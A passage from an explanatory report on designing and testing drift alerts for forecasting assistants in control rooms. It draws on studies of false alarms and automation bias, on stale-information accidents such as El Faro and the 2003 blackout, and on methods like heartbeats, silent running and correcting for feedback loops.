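This makes the 70% figure especially misleading for drift alerts. The earlier monitor whose alerts were correct 16% of the time is still right in 95% of all periods, and one that never raised an alert would be right in 99%. Rein and colleagues found the same problem with Conflict Probe, an FAA tool that predicts when aircraft will come too close. It met their criterion when they counted all the aircraft pairs it had correctly ignored, but not when they counted none.

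Rein and colleagues found no reliable relation between performance and the share of alerts that are correct, though that share ought to be a better guide. In one study, students searching images did much better with an aid than without it, even though only 23% of its alerts were correct. They had no other task and could check each alert by looking at the image.

Wickens and Colcombe, in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, even found a benefit from extra false alarms. Student pilots used a joystick to keep a cursor on target while watching a small traffic display for aircraft on a collision course. The alert was right in 75% of 80 cases in each experiment, but it made 10 misses and 10 false alarms in one and 4 misses and 16 false alarms in the other. With more false alarms, the pilots complied less with the alerts but judged conflicts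 more accurately and kept the cursor closer to its target.

The benefit of a lower threshold may depend on how common conflicts are. More than half of the aircraft in these experiments were on a collision course. Lowering the threshold reduced the share of alerts that were correct only from 78% to 72% and raised the share of silences that were correct from 71% to 82%, so the pilots had less reason to keep checking the display. Where real changes are rare, silence is nearly always correct already, and a lower threshold would mostly add false alarms.

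### False alarms with a visible cause

Some false alarms are easier to accept than others. Rein and colleagues report that controllers generally find Conflict Probe's false and nuisance alerts too frequent. They also describe an FAA analysis that treated some of these alerts as less wrong than others. Two aircraft at the same height must stay five nautical miles apart, so an alert about a pair that passes just outside that limit is technically false. Many controllers would watch such a pair anyway, so the analysis counted it as partly a conflict.

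An alert about a forecast of 41 entries is false if only 39 aircraft arrive, but the supervisor can see the storm and understand why the assistant warned her. An alert caused by a faulty sensor teaches her nothing, and a few of those could make her doubt the other alerts. Engineers should record the two kinds of false alert separately when they review a monitor, because a single false-alarm rate doesn't distinguish them.

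However, in all the studies in both reviews, people had access to the same raw data as the aid, so pilots and baggage screeners could look for themselves. The supervisor can't check a forecast for 15:00 by looking at the sky at 13:30, so she may be less forgiving than the people in these experiments. Showing the storm's old and new positions side by side would give her at least part of the evidence.

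*Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024) reports a meta-analysis of experiments in which people more often acted on alarms without checking them when a larger share of the alarms were correct. They checked more often as the aid got worse, and there was weak evidence (p = 0.08) that missed events increased checking more than false alarms did. At the same false-alarm rate, false alarms take far more of a supervisor's time if she has to open three other programs to check each one than if checking takes ten seconds.

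Schuler also ran an experiment with 125 people, who steered a cursor while looking for threats in images. They adjusted their responses to the aid as they learned how often it was right. They also accepted lower accuracy in finding threats so they could give more attention to steering. This may be a reasonable way to handle two tasks at once, though it could look like carelessness to the aid's designers.

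### Graded alerts

A graded alert shows how likely or serious a problem is, for example with amber for "possible" and red for "probable". This should help people decide how quickly to respond, but the evidence is mixed. Wickens and Colcombe cite a 1988 experiment in which graded alerts helped people respond to the alerted task when their other task was difficult. In another experiment, from 2002, graded alerts made visual searches more accurate, but the participants had no other task.

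Wickens and Colcombe found no overall advantage of three alert levels over two in their own experiments. With 12 pilots and equal numbers of misses and false alarms, graded alerts sped up responses when the cursor was easy to control and slowed them when it was hard. This is the opposite of what a busy control room needs. It also conflicts with the 1988 result, so the effect may depend on details of the tasks.

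In that experiment, the alert level indicated how likely a conflict was. There was a real conflict in 81% of cases with a red alert, 48% with an amber alert and 28% with no alert. But the pilots made the same yes-or-no judgment in every case, so they had to interpret an amber alert but had no separate response to it.

Alert levels may be more useful if each one corresponds to a different action. An amber level at a 10% chance of overload would match the limit worked out earlier for bringing in the second team, and a red level at 20% would match the limit for holding or rerouting flights. Once the spare team has left, a 15% chance no longer calls for any action, so the amber level should disappear.

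People may also benefit from knowing how reliable the alerts are in general. Schuler found that people given this information adapted slightly faster than those who had to learn it from experience. Operators of a drift monitor might need it more than his participants did, because real changes are rare and they could take months to learn how often the alerts are right. None of these experiments tested alerts about outdated forecasts, so their results are only a starting point for trials with supervisors and dispatchers.

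### Priorities, grouping and escalation

Industrial plants have dealt with excessive alarms for decades. Under ISA-18.2, the American alarm-management standard for the process industries, an average of about six alarms an hour per operator is acceptable, and about twelve is the most that is manageable. More than ten in ten minutes counts as an alarm flood. The standard also suggests that about 80% of alarms should be low priority, 15% medium and 5% high, so that high-priority alarms stand out.

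Drift alerts need to meet these limits, but meeting them is far from sufficient. With the lowest threshold considered earlier, the 20 sectors would raise about four false alarms an hour, which is within the limit of six, yet nearly every alert could be false. The limits also cover all the alarms that reach an operator, including those from the supervisor's other equipment. The 2021 competition allowed only 1.5 alarms a day, about a hundredth of the acceptable industrial rate. An alarm in a plant often calls for one quick action, but a drift alert that reopens a staffing plan is closer to an alarm in the competition, which called for a study of the whole grid.

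An alert's priority should depend on the possible harm and the time left to prevent it. Suppose three alerts arrive at 13:30. The supervisor's sector has a 69% chance of overload and a deadline of 14:15 for preventing it. A second sector has a 30% chance and a deadline of 13:40. A third has a 90% chance of overload at 19:00 and a deadline of 18:00. If an overload would be equally bad in all three, she should look at the second sector first, although sorting by probability would put it last.

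One storm can raise alerts in many sectors at once, and the assistant should group them. A single message could name the storm, list the affected sectors and put the most urgent decision at the top. Grouping by cause also helps the operator see when one remedy, such as holding departures from a single airport, would help several sectors. If one sector's problem turns out to have a different cause, the assistant should give it a separate alert that doesn't disappear when the storm passes.

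When the supervisor acknowledges an alert, the sound can stop, but the forecast is still out of date. The assistant should keep the plan marked as doubtful until she changes it or decides to keep it. Separate buttons for "plan changed", "keep the plan" and "wrong data" would take no longer to press than a single "OK", and would give the engineers a record of which alerts were useful. American Airlines' staff similarly had different buttons for rejecting a route and for postponing it.

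She may also want to snooze an alert while she deals with something more urgent. ISA-18.2 allows operators to suppress an alarm temporarily, with controls to bring it back. For a drift alert, the maximum snooze time should depend on the deadline for the decision. If she needs 15 minutes to arrange ground holds with the flow managers before 14:15, the alert should return by 14:00 at the latest, and sooner if the forecast gets worse.

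Escalation can follow the same timetable. If she hasn't acknowledged the alert by 13:45, it could also go to her deputy, and at 14:00 to the flow manager, who has the authority to hold the flights. Each message should name everyone who has already received the alert. Otherwise two people may act on it, or each may assume the other has.

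## How stale predictions come to be trusted

An operator who has received no alert can still look at the forecast's time stamp, but a time stamp is only useful if it records the right event. Researchers who study communication networks measure staleness by the age of information, which is the present time minus the time at which the source generated the newest data received so far:

A(t) = t − u(t)

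Here t is the current time and u(t) is the time stamp of the newest data received. *Privacy Leakage in Discrete Time Updating Systems* (2022) uses this formula and credits the measure to Kaul and colleagues.

Suppose a weather radar produces an image every 10 minutes, and each image takes 5 minutes to reach the supervisor. The latest image is 5 minutes old when it arrives and 15 minutes old just before the next one replaces it, so its average age is 10 minutes. *On The Age Of Information In Status Update Systems With Packet Management* (Costa, Codreanu and Ephremides, 2015) calls the highest age, here 15 minutes, the peak age. It also considers senders that discard some updates instead of using network capacity to send old ones. *Age of Information* (Yates, Sun and colleagues, 2020) surveys many such ways to keep data fresh with limited resources.

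A forecast's age should be that of the oldest input that matters to it. The time the data arrived can understate this age because data can already be old when they arrive. The time a computer drew an image can also understate it, since the computer can redraw old data every second. If the assistant computes a forecast at 13:30 from flight data of 13:29 and weather data of 11:50, the forecast is 100 minutes old with respect to the storm.

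Age alone can mislead too, because old data stay correct while conditions are steady. If the storm hasn't moved since 11:50, the delay does no harm. Maatouk, Kriouile and colleagues (2019), in *The Age of Incorrect Information*, therefore introduced a measure that takes account of whether the data are still correct. The version in *Age of Incorrect Information in Random Access Channels without Feedback* (2023) is

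Ω = δ · (t − S)

where δ is 1 if the receiver's estimate is wrong and 0 if it is right, and S is the time at which the estimate last became wrong. If the storm turned at 13:10, the weather data at 13:30 are 100 minutes old but have been wrong for only 20. The supervisor would rather know the second number, but she can't calculate it from old data, because they don't reveal whether the storm has turned. Investigators can work it out afterwards. During the afternoon she has to make do with the age and a rough idea of how fast conditions are changing.

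The three cases below come from official investigations. In each, things went wrong because old or missing information looked current, which could happen with any forecast. None involved a learned model, so they offer no evidence about concept drift.

### El Faro

The cargo ship El Faro sank near the Bahamas on 1 October 2015 after sailing into Hurricane Joaquin, and all 33 people aboard died. Investigators recovered the voyage recorder, which held more than 26 hours of data and conversation from the bridge, so the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) could compare what the officers said with the weather information they had. Its report, *Sinking of US Cargo Vessel SS El Faro* (2017), is an unusually detailed account of people using an outdated forecast.

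The captain preferred a routing program called the Bon Voyage System (BVS), which drew the storm and its forecast track on a map. The supplier emailed him a new file every six hours. The storm data came from the National Hurricane Center and were usually about six hours old when they arrived, because each file included only data available 20 to 25 minutes before the scheduled delivery, and the center often issued its advisories a few minutes after that cutoff. On 30 September it issued one at 16:49, so the 17:00 file still contained the advisory from 10:53. The supplier sent a supplementary file with the current advisory half an hour later, but only to users who had requested it, and the captain had not.

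The same advisories reached the bridge with little delay through a satellite terminal called Sat-C. They came as text, so an officer had to plot the coordinates by hand.

On the last night, the captain didn't download the 23:02 file until 04:45. At 05:03 he compared it with an advisory that had just arrived through Sat-C and complained of "conflicting reports as to where the center of the storm is". The table gives the age of the BVS information at that moment, measured in four ways.

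| Event | Time | Age at 05:03 |
|---|---|---|
| The captain downloads the file | 04:45 | 18 minutes |
| The supplier emails the file | 23:02 | 6 hours |
| The hurricane center issues the advisory | 16:49 | 12 hours 14 minutes |
| The center starts the forecast in that advisory | about 14:00 | about 15 hours |

The NTSB concluded that the captain most likely did not realise that Sat-C was more current. According to PassageMaker, the Coast Guard found that neither he nor the deck officers knew about the delay built into BVS.

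The file for the morning of 30 September was even older. The NTSB's *Sinking of the US Cargo Vessel El Faro*, a short digest of the investigation, traces its storm data to an advisory issued at 16:51 the previous day. Because of a fault in the supplier's system, the file was a copy of the one sent six hours earlier. Such a copy looks much like a new forecast that shows no change in the storm. The captain downloaded the file at 06:08, and at 06:24 he and the chief mate moved the route slightly south, using a forecast more than 13 hours old.

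Old forecasts were unusually bad for this hurricane. The next table compares each advisory's error in locating the storm at 08:00 on 1 October, soon after the ship sank, with the forecasting center's average error over the previous five years.

| Scheduled release | Forecast period | Error for Joaquin (nautical miles) | Average error (nautical miles) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 September, 11:00 | 48 hours | 180 | 77 |
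| 29 September, 23:00 | 36 hours | 104 | 60 |
| 30 September, 11:00 | 24 hours | 62 | 45 |
| 30 September, 23:00 | 12 hours | 25 | 28 |

Using a forecast made 36 hours ahead instead of 12 would normally have added 32 nautical miles of error, but with Hurricane Joaquin it added 79. Fresh data were also inexact. The advisory that arrived at 04:47 placed the hurricane 11 nautical miles from the ship, while investigators later calculated that the distance was about 28.

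The captain also had plenty of warning. After an advisory arrived at 22:53, the third mate worked out that the ship would pass 22 nautical miles from the centre of the storm at 04:00, in winds of 100 knots. He called the captain twice and suggested turning south. The second mate called at 01:20 with a similar proposal, but the captain kept to the planned route.

The NTSB found that the ship was receiving enough weather information for the captain to make his decisions. It attributed the sinking and the deaths mainly to the captain, who did too little to avoid the hurricane, relied on outdated forecasts and mustered the crew too late. Contributing factors included poor teamwork on the bridge, weak company oversight, flooding and loss of propulsion. An accurate label of the forecast's age would have cleared up the confusion at 05:03, but by then the ship was in the storm. The label might have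 helped more at 06:24 the previous morning, when several other routes were still open.

### Weather radar in the cockpit

Many pilots carry a display that shows rain and storms in a mosaic of images from NEXRAD, the American network of ground radars. The display gives the mosaic's age in minutes, counted from when the mosaic was created, not from when the radars observed the weather (General Aviation News, 2012).

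In a safety alert issued in June 2012 and revised in December 2015, the NTSB (2012) warned that the oldest data in a mosaic could, in extreme cases, be 15 to 20 minutes older than the displayed age. In such a case, an image marked as 5 minutes old could contain data that are 20 to 25 minutes old. The agency did not believe these cases were typical.

The gaps were smaller in the two fatal accidents that the agency cited. In one, described by the US Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA), the last three images the pilot received were probably labeled one minute old, but the weather in them was six, seven and almost eight minutes old. The aircraft flew into a developing rain shower and broke up, killing the pilot and four passengers. Nobody can know whether a correct label would have changed his route.

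A storm moving at 30 knots covers 4 nautical miles in 8 minutes and 10 in 20 minutes. A pilot who knows the true age of the radar image can allow for that movement, but not for a storm that has formed since the radar sweep.

Specialists had known about the problem for years. Air Facts Journal quotes a column about two new cockpit displays from the April 2003 issue of *Flying*. The columnist wrote that nobody had been able to tell him how the displayed age related to the time of the radar sweep, and he guessed that they differed by 10 to 20 minutes.

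According to Aviation Week, pilots now have ample written guidance on the delay. Its writer nevertheless found 13 accidents in which the NTSB's analysis mentioned NEXRAD, eight of them involving loss of control in flight. The count doesn't show how often the delay was to blame, or how many pilots used the same images safely. Still, displaying the right number would be safer than relying on a pilot in bad weather to remember the guidance and correct the label in his head.

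### The blackout of August 2003

On 14 August 2003 a blackout hit an area of the United States and Canada where about 50 million people lived. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) puts the affected load at 61,800 megawatts and the cost in the United States at between $4 billion and $10 billion. When the blackout began shortly after 16:00, the control room of FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, had already been in trouble for nearly two hours.

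FirstEnergy's operators received no new alarms after 14:14 because their alarm software had failed without warning. They took more than 90 minutes to suspect a fault, according to *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), a report by NERC, which oversees the grid's reliability. IT World Canada reports that the main alarm server failed at 14:41 and that a backup took over automatically, then failed at 14:54. No alarm appeared when the first major line went out of service at 15:05. The Los Angeles Times' *Task Force Reports on Failures Behind Blackout* reports that three high-voltage lines failed after touching trees while the operators, unaware of this, did nothing to contain the outage.

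FirstEnergy received warnings by telephone. At 14:32 the neighbouring utility AEP called to ask about a shared line that had briefly disconnected. FirstEnergy's operators dismissed the report because their system had raised no alarm for that line, but the alarm system had stopped working 18 minutes before the call.

The regional coordinator, MISO, might have noticed the danger, but its own state estimator couldn't produce a reliable solution. This software combines measurements into a model of the whole grid using data on which lines are in service, and it lacked the current status of some lines. IT World Canada reports that an engineer turned off an automatic trigger to check the network manually, then went to lunch and forgot to turn the trigger back on.

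The final report lists the silent alarm failure as one of the direct causes, according to The Register (2004). NERC also held FirstEnergy's operators partly responsible for not recognising the failure. If they had known, they could have warned MISO and the neighbouring utilities to watch the area more closely, although no specific procedure required this. The criticism of the operators seems somewhat harsh, since their equipment gave no sign of the fault, though such a long silence in a busy control room was a clue.

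### Automation bias, complacency and plan continuation

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of looking for or using other evidence. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, tested it with students in a simulated flight task. Some had a computer that pointed out events on the instruments and recommended actions, usually correctly. When it failed to mention an event, the students using it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those who had only the instruments. Students also followed wrong recommendations that contradicted instruments they knew to be reliable.

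Complacency is a related failure, in which people stop checking an aid because it seems to be working. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh asked people to steer and manage fuel in a simulator while an automated system monitored for malfunctions. After about 20 minutes, people were much worse at noticing the system's failures if its reliability stayed constant than if it kept changing. When monitoring was their only task, they noticed the failures very well in both conditions. This result fits better with a busy operator who spends her attention where she thinks she needs it than with the lazy operator that the word "complacency" suggests.

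Plan continuation means keeping to a plan after the reasons for it no longer hold. *The Role of Situation Assessment and Flight Experience in Pilots' Decisions to Continue Visual Flight Rules Flight into Adverse Weather* (Wiegmann, Goh and O'Hare, 2002) reports a simulator study in which pilots who met bad weather early in a flight flew further into it before diverting than pilots who met it late. They were also more optimistic about the weather. If pilots continued because they didn't want to waste the effort they had already invested, as one popular explanation holds, those who met the weather late should have been more reluctant to turn back. Less experienced pilots also flew further into the weather than more experienced ones. Wiegmann and colleagues suggest that misjudging the weather may be at least as important as a willingness to take risks.

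Someone who misjudges the situation may need better data, but someone who understands the danger and continues anyway may need a colleague with the authority to object.

The NTSB offers several possible explanations for why El Faro's captain trusted an outdated forecast, including confirmation bias (favouring information that supports an existing belief), overconfidence from surviving earlier storms, and pressure to keep to the schedule. He expected the hurricane to turn north and leave him on its safer side, and he may have noticed only the forecasts that agreed. He died in the accident, so these explanations remain guesses.

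Some evidence also counts against the idea that the captain was generally reluctant to change plans. A month earlier, he had avoided Tropical Storm Erika by taking a route 160 nautical miles longer, and his managers thanked him for the update. Automation bias does not explain why he preferred BVS to Sat-C, since both were automated and repeated the same center's forecasts. BVS drew a map and Sat-C printed coordinates, so convenience may be enough to explain his preference. Two mates with access to the same information reached the right conclusion and called him.

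Automation bias fits the call from AEP better, because the operators trusted their silent alarms over a human report. It explains little about the cockpit radar, where a pilot can believe the "1 minute" reading without ignoring any evidence on the display. Training pilots to be more sceptical would help only if they knew how many minutes to add to the reading.

### Safeguards and what they cost

The simplest safeguard is to display the age of the underlying data. Each program in the chain has to pass on the original time stamp instead of replacing it with its own. For a mosaic, the display could give a range, such as "radar data 6 to 14 minutes old". A planning assistant with 200 data streams can't show 200 ages, and the oldest stream may be irrelevant, so it should show the age of the oldest input that could change the plan. Engineers have to decide which inputs those are, and they can get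 this wrong. If a time stamp is missing, the display should show "age unknown".

Even a correct age requires the operator to judge how old is too old. An expiry time makes that judgment in advance. Suppose important changes arrive at random at a rate of λ per hour. The chance that none has occurred since the source generated the data is

e^(−λA)

where A is the age in hours. If the supervisor will accept a 10% chance that the data have become misleading, they expire when λA reaches 0.105. With one important change every ten hours, that takes 63 minutes. With one every hour, as on a stormy afternoon, it takes about 6 minutes.

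The radar in the earlier example delivers images that are 5 to 15 minutes old, so a 6-minute limit would leave the screen without valid data 90% of the time. The engineers could speed up the radar feed, or the supervisor could accept more risk by setting a 15-minute limit, with up to a 22% chance that something important has changed. An expiry time shorter than the normal peak age will cause constant warnings, and operators will soon ignore them.

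A simpler rule for scheduled forecasts is that each expires when the next is due. The hurricane center's main advisories came out every six hours, so the BVS software could have marked the 17:00 advisory as outdated from 23:00, even without a connection. The file emailed at 23:02 would then have been marked as outdated on arrival, giving the captain a reason to check Sat-C. This rule would also have exposed the duplicated file.

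A heartbeat is a regular signal that proves a monitor is running. A separate program, the watchdog, warns the operator if the signal stops. With a signal every minute and a warning after three missed signals, FirstEnergy's operators could have learned of the fault in about three minutes instead of 90. Waiting for three misses prevents many false alarms. If one signal in 1,000 were lost at random, a warning after a single miss would cause more than one false alarm a day, while three losses in a row would almost never happen. The actual reduction in false alarms would be smaller, because network faults tend to last and can block several signals in a row.

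If the watchdog only checks for a signal from the server, it can report no fault while the alarm program on that server is stuck. It is safer to insert an artificial fault at the start of the chain and check that an alarm comes out at the end. For a drift monitor, the fault could be a recorded stretch of shifted traffic data, inserted every hour, that the monitor has to flag. These test alerts need a separate channel, because an operator who sees one by mistake could change a plan for no reason. The watchdog can fail too, so the display should include something, such as a running clock, that visibly stops when the watchdog does.

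The assistant also has to withdraw advice that no longer holds. When the weather data behind a recommendation expire, it can mark the recommendation as withdrawn, give the reason, and ask each recipient to confirm. This requires a record of who received the recommendation and which forecast it used. The FAA's SMART recommendations pass through a national command center to local managers, so a correction on the first screen would leave later copies unchanged. Printed copies are even harder to correct, because the airline staff who carried printed DWR routes to dispatchers would have had to walk back with a correction.

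Withdrawing a stale prediction can leave the operator without advice just as conditions become difficult. The last raw data should usually stay visible, clearly marked with their age, since an old storm position is often better than none. Frequent withdrawals would also bring back the problems of constant re-planning.

The operator therefore needs a fallback plan that doesn't depend on the missing forecast. If the weather feed fails at noon, the supervisor could assume the stormy-day standard error of 6 entries instead of 3, which would justify keeping the second team when 34 entries are predicted. The extra team would turn out to be unnecessary about five times in six.

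A fallback plan also needs a deadline for switching to it. El Faro passed several channels through which it could have left the storm's path, and at 02:47 the second mate remarked that they were "pretty much committed now". A voyage plan could have made diversion the default at each channel, allowing the captain to continue only if an advisory from the past six hours showed the storm at a safe distance. The route he had taken to avoid an earlier storm, Erika, was 160 nautical miles longer, which would have added eight hours at 20 knots, and on many voyages the diversion would have been unnecessary.

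### When the drift monitor is silent

A drift monitor that raises no alert may have found no change, or it may have stopped working. Users cannot tell which unless the display shows it, and the difference matters most in bad weather.

The monitor from the section on thresholds detects 95% of real changes and raises an alert in 5% of the other periods. On a stormy afternoon, when 20% of periods contain a real change, the chance of a change in a period with no alert is 1.3%. If storms also disrupt the monitor's data feeds, so that it is out of action 30% of the time, and the supervisor can't tell when this happens, that chance is 8%. With a reliable heartbeat, she would know whether it was 1.3% or still 20%.

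A monitor's false alarms are a rough sign that it is still working. With a threshold of 5, the 20 sectors in the earlier example produce one every 5.8 hours on average. If they occur at random, the chance of a whole day without one is only about 1.6%, so engineers who see such a day should check the monitor before taking the silence as evidence that the predictions are still sound.

The lack of an alert from a working monitor is also only limited evidence that a forecast is still valid. An input monitor can't detect the airlines' new habit of flying around storms, and an error monitor can't detect errors until outcomes arrive. The CUSUM monitor in the earlier example was working normally, but it raised no alert for an hour and three quarters after traffic began to rise. A green light marked "forecast valid" would be wrong in each of these cases.

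The display should state what the monitor has checked instead of showing a green light, for example: "No change found in weather or traffic inputs as of 13:25. The 15:00 forecast has not been checked against actual traffic." This takes more space, and some operators will find it tiresome. But if a colleague in the next sector calls to say that pilots are turning towards that sector, a supervisor whose own screen shows no alert will have less reason to dismiss the call.

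## Testing drift alerts and the rules that require monitoring

A supervisor can rely on a drift monitor only if somebody has tested it as part of the whole process. The weather feed, the forecast, the alert and the supervisor's own decision all have to work before her options expire.

### What to measure

Suppose that a centre replays 60 past afternoons to supervisors in a simulator. Before the test, experienced staff decide for each afternoon whether the original staffing plan needed to change. The results might look like this:

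| | Plan needed to change | Plan was still sound |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor changed it | 9 | 6 |
| Supervisor kept it | 3 | 42 |

The supervisors missed 3 of the 12 necessary re-plans and made 6 needless ones. Suppose also that the monitor raised an alert on 11 of the 12 afternoons that needed a new plan, and on 9 of the other 48. Judged alone, the monitor did well, detecting 92% of changes with 0.15 false alarms per shift. But the supervisors changed the plan on only 75% of the afternoons that needed it. On one of the three missed afternoons, there was no alert. On another, the alert came after the last option had expired, and on the third, the supervisor read it in time and kept her plan. A lower threshold would probably help with the first two, but not with the third.

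The staff should use the data available at the time, not the outcome, to judge whether a plan needed to change. If they went by outcomes, they would count most sensible responses to a 16% chance of overload as needless.

Testing drift alerts also requires agreement on what makes an alert correct. Badea and colleagues write that a drift alarm can mean that a change is detectable, that it affects information the model uses, or that it worsens a particular measure of performance. An alert about harmless drift is correct by the first standard but a false alarm by the last. For the supervisor, a reasonable standard is whether the plan needed to be reviewed.

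Engineers should record the time left to act as well as the detection delay. An alert at 13:30 leaves the supervisor 45 minutes to request ground holds and 70 minutes to request reroutes. The average time left can mislead, because one alert that leaves 90 minutes and one that leaves none average 45. A better measure is the share of alerts that left enough time for the cheapest adequate response.

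### Replaying past days and injecting changes

Engineers who replay past days to set a threshold or test the whole chain have to feed in the data as they originally arrived. Archives often record when a radar made an observation but not when the control room received it. If a noon radar image reached the control room at 12:05, a replay that supplies it at noon makes the monitor look five minutes faster than it was. Archivists may also have filled gaps and corrected errors that the test should include.

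Real changes are rare, and often nobody knows exactly when they began, so engineers also need to inject artificial ones. Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, combined injection with replay, using the records of 143,049 patients from seven Toronto hospitals. Their model predicted every 24 hours whether a patient would die in hospital within two weeks. To choose a drift detector, they added random noise to the data or swapped input features, and compared how well several methods detected the changes. Maximum mean discrepancy applied to a classifier's outputs performed best. They then replayed the data from March 2019 to August 2020 as if it were arriving live, running the detector each day on the latest 14 days.

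For a control room, the injected changes should include faults as well as shifts in traffic. Engineers can freeze a feed, send the same weather file twice, or put a new time stamp on old data. They need many trials of each fault, because a monitor that misses 5% of a certain kind still has a 4.6% chance of catching all 60 in a 60-trial test.

In *TRACE*, Zuniga, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) built a public benchmark by altering 1,918 recordings of a simulated agent doing household tasks. In each, they moved an object, corrupted what the agent perceived, disrupted its choice of actions, imposed a new rule such as a locked fridge, or handed control to a scripted human. A model must identify which layer of the system changed, who was responsible, how the change happened and when it began.

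At first, the model identified the exact step where the change began in 98% of the altered recordings, with an average error of 0.06 steps. But the program that injected the changes filled in one data field only from that step onward, so the field revealed the answer. When the researchers blanked it, exact matches fell to 22% and the average error rose to 8.4 steps. A recurrent network with a tuned cut-off later reduced the error to 4.1 steps and came within three steps in 67% of cases.

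The other results without the leak were mixed. Macro-F1 combines missed cases and false identifications, averages over the categories, and equals 1 for a perfect model. By this measure, the models scored 0.69 to 0.76 on the affected layer and 0.81 to 0.87 on who was responsible, but only 0.46 to 0.51 on the mechanism. Logistic regression, a much simpler method, did nearly as well as the neural networks.

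Any test that uses injection could have the same leak. If engineers move a storm in the weather data but leave the surrounding winds unchanged, the monitor may detect that mismatch instead of the storm.

TRACE provides less evidence about false alarms and delay. Zuniga and colleagues rejected any injected change that had no visible effect on behaviour, so the benchmark excludes the harmless drift that causes many false alarms. They calculated the scores above only on altered recordings. The recurrent networks processed each recording forwards and backwards, so they could use later events to locate the change. A live monitor can't do that, so the error of 4.1 steps is not a detection delay. As in the power-grid alarm competition, no operators took part, and the researchers caution that good scores may not predict how well real operators diagnose a problem.

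### Simulations with operators and silent running

A simulation with operators tests whether they understand an alert and act on it, but it can easily make them seem more attentive than they normally are. If every half-hour session contains a storm, they will look for storms, whereas at work they might wait weeks for an alert that matters. The test therefore needs long uneventful stretches. It also needs some sessions in which the monitor has failed.

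The evaluation plan for AI4REALNET, the European project on power grids, railways and air traffic, contains 62 performance indicators and 12 scenarios, according to CORDIS. Programs called perturbation agents simulate cyberattacks and failures, and the project measures how well the AI recovers. Separate protocols assess operators' workload, trust and experience of the software. The project's summary, *Evaluation and test protocols*, divides the work into two validation campaigns.

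The project's public summaries do not yet include results from either campaign. *AINETUS*, a slide presentation by the project's coordinator, Bessa, lists alarm functions that predict when an AI agent will fail, and gives March 2027 as the project's end date. CORDIS also lists a 2025 paper by Viebahn and colleagues on users' experience of a decision-support tool for grid congestion. Recovery is worth measuring, but measuring it is a poor substitute for measuring detection delay, because an AI agent might restore the grid quickly in a simulation but warn the operator too late for the warning to be useful.

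In silent running, the monitor receives live data, but only the engineers see its alerts. The method is common advice in medicine. In *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) suggest it for hospitals introducing a model in a new setting. *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* (2025) notes that the necessary length of a silent trial depends on how common the outcome is and how far ahead the model predicts.

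Such trials are slow when important changes are rare. If one occurs every ten days, a three-month trial includes about nine. A monitor that detects eight of them has a measured detection rate of 89%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 52% to almost 100%.

The engineers should also record when supervisors notice each change without the monitor's help, because only a comparison with existing practice will show whether the alerts add anything. If a supervisor has already requested ground holds at 13:20 because a colleague telephoned, a correct alert at 13:30 adds nothing.

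### When a successful alert looks false

The accuracy of alerts is harder to measure once operators can see them, because an effective response can make a correct alert look like a false alarm. Suppose the supervisor responds to the 13:30 alert by holding flights on the ground, and only 36 aircraft enter the sector. There is no overload, so a simple log will record a false alarm.

*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025) gives the example of a model that predicts a patient with sepsis will develop dangerously low blood pressure within six hours. Doctors give fluids and hydrocortisone, the patient's blood pressure does not drop, and the model appears to have overestimated the risk.

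*Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) simulated the effect with a published hospital model. In the simulation, some of the model's alerts led to extra treatment, which sometimes prevented the predicted harm. As treatment became more frequent and more effective, the model's measured accuracy fell sharply, although its predictions did not change. A hospital might then abandon a good model. Retraining could be just as harmful. For example, a traffic model retrained on afternoons with ground holds may predict that storms will rarely cause overloads.

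A prediction can also help cause the outcome it predicts. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2025) examines models that stay accurate after deployment while making outcomes worse. In air traffic, flow managers might respond to an overload alert by cutting a sector's permitted capacity from 40 aircraft to 34. If 36 then arrive, the log will record the predicted overload, even though the original capacity would have been enough.

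The simplest remedy is to check a quantity that the response doesn't affect. If the supervisor adds a second controller team, the same aircraft still arrive, so engineers can compare the number of entries with the forecast. If she holds flights, they can add those flights back to the count. They can also rerun the afternoon in a simulator with the original plan. Simulation is easier for traffic and power grids than for patients, although the simulator has to represent how pilots or other operators would have behaved.

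Another remedy is to withhold some alerts at random and record the outcomes. Ansari and colleagues note that this gives accurate estimates but may put patients at risk once clinicians depend on the model. A control room might accept this for borderline alerts, but not for one that predicts a 69% chance of overload. The sample would also be small. If a centre withheld 20 alerts in a year and 12 overloads followed, the estimated share of correct alerts would be 60%, with a confidence interval from 36% to 81%.

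A centre could instead track the total number of overloads. However, Ansari and colleagues point out that hospital outcomes can improve because of the season or a change in practice, and can fail to improve because staff ignore an accurate model.

Their own method corrects the measured accuracy by estimating how much harm the alerts prevented. Let D be an overload, A an alert, and E the effect of the assistant on the overall chance of an overload, which is negative if it helps. The share of alerts that would have been correct without any response is

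P(D | A) − E / P(A)

Suppose a system issues alerts on 100 of 1,000 afternoons, and overloads follow on 15 of those 100. The alerts appear to be correct 15% of the time. If responses to the alerts prevented 45 overloads, E is −45/1,000 = −0.045, and the corrected share is 0.15 + 0.045/0.10 = 60%.

To estimate E, engineers need to know how often operators intervened before and after the assistant was introduced, and how much the intervention changes the chance of an overload. If supervisors used a second team on 3% of afternoons before and 12% afterwards, and each use of the team lowers the chance of an overload by 50 percentage points, then E is −0.5 × (0.12 − 0.03) = −0.045.

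In simulations, the corrected figures closely matched the true ones, while the uncorrected share of correct alerts was off by about 65%. But the correction depends on an accurate estimate of the intervention's effect. Supervisors call in a second team on the most difficult afternoons, so a plain comparison with other afternoons would underestimate how much the team helps. The method also handles only yes-or-no outcomes with a single prediction per case, whereas a traffic assistant revises its forecast all afternoon.

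Missed changes are easier to count than false alarms. If the assistant influences people only through its alerts, it has no effect on afternoons without an alert, so any overload on those afternoons is a miss. This assumption fails if supervisors become less watchful because they take the absence of an alert to mean that nothing is wrong.

### Sepsis alerts at the start of the pandemic

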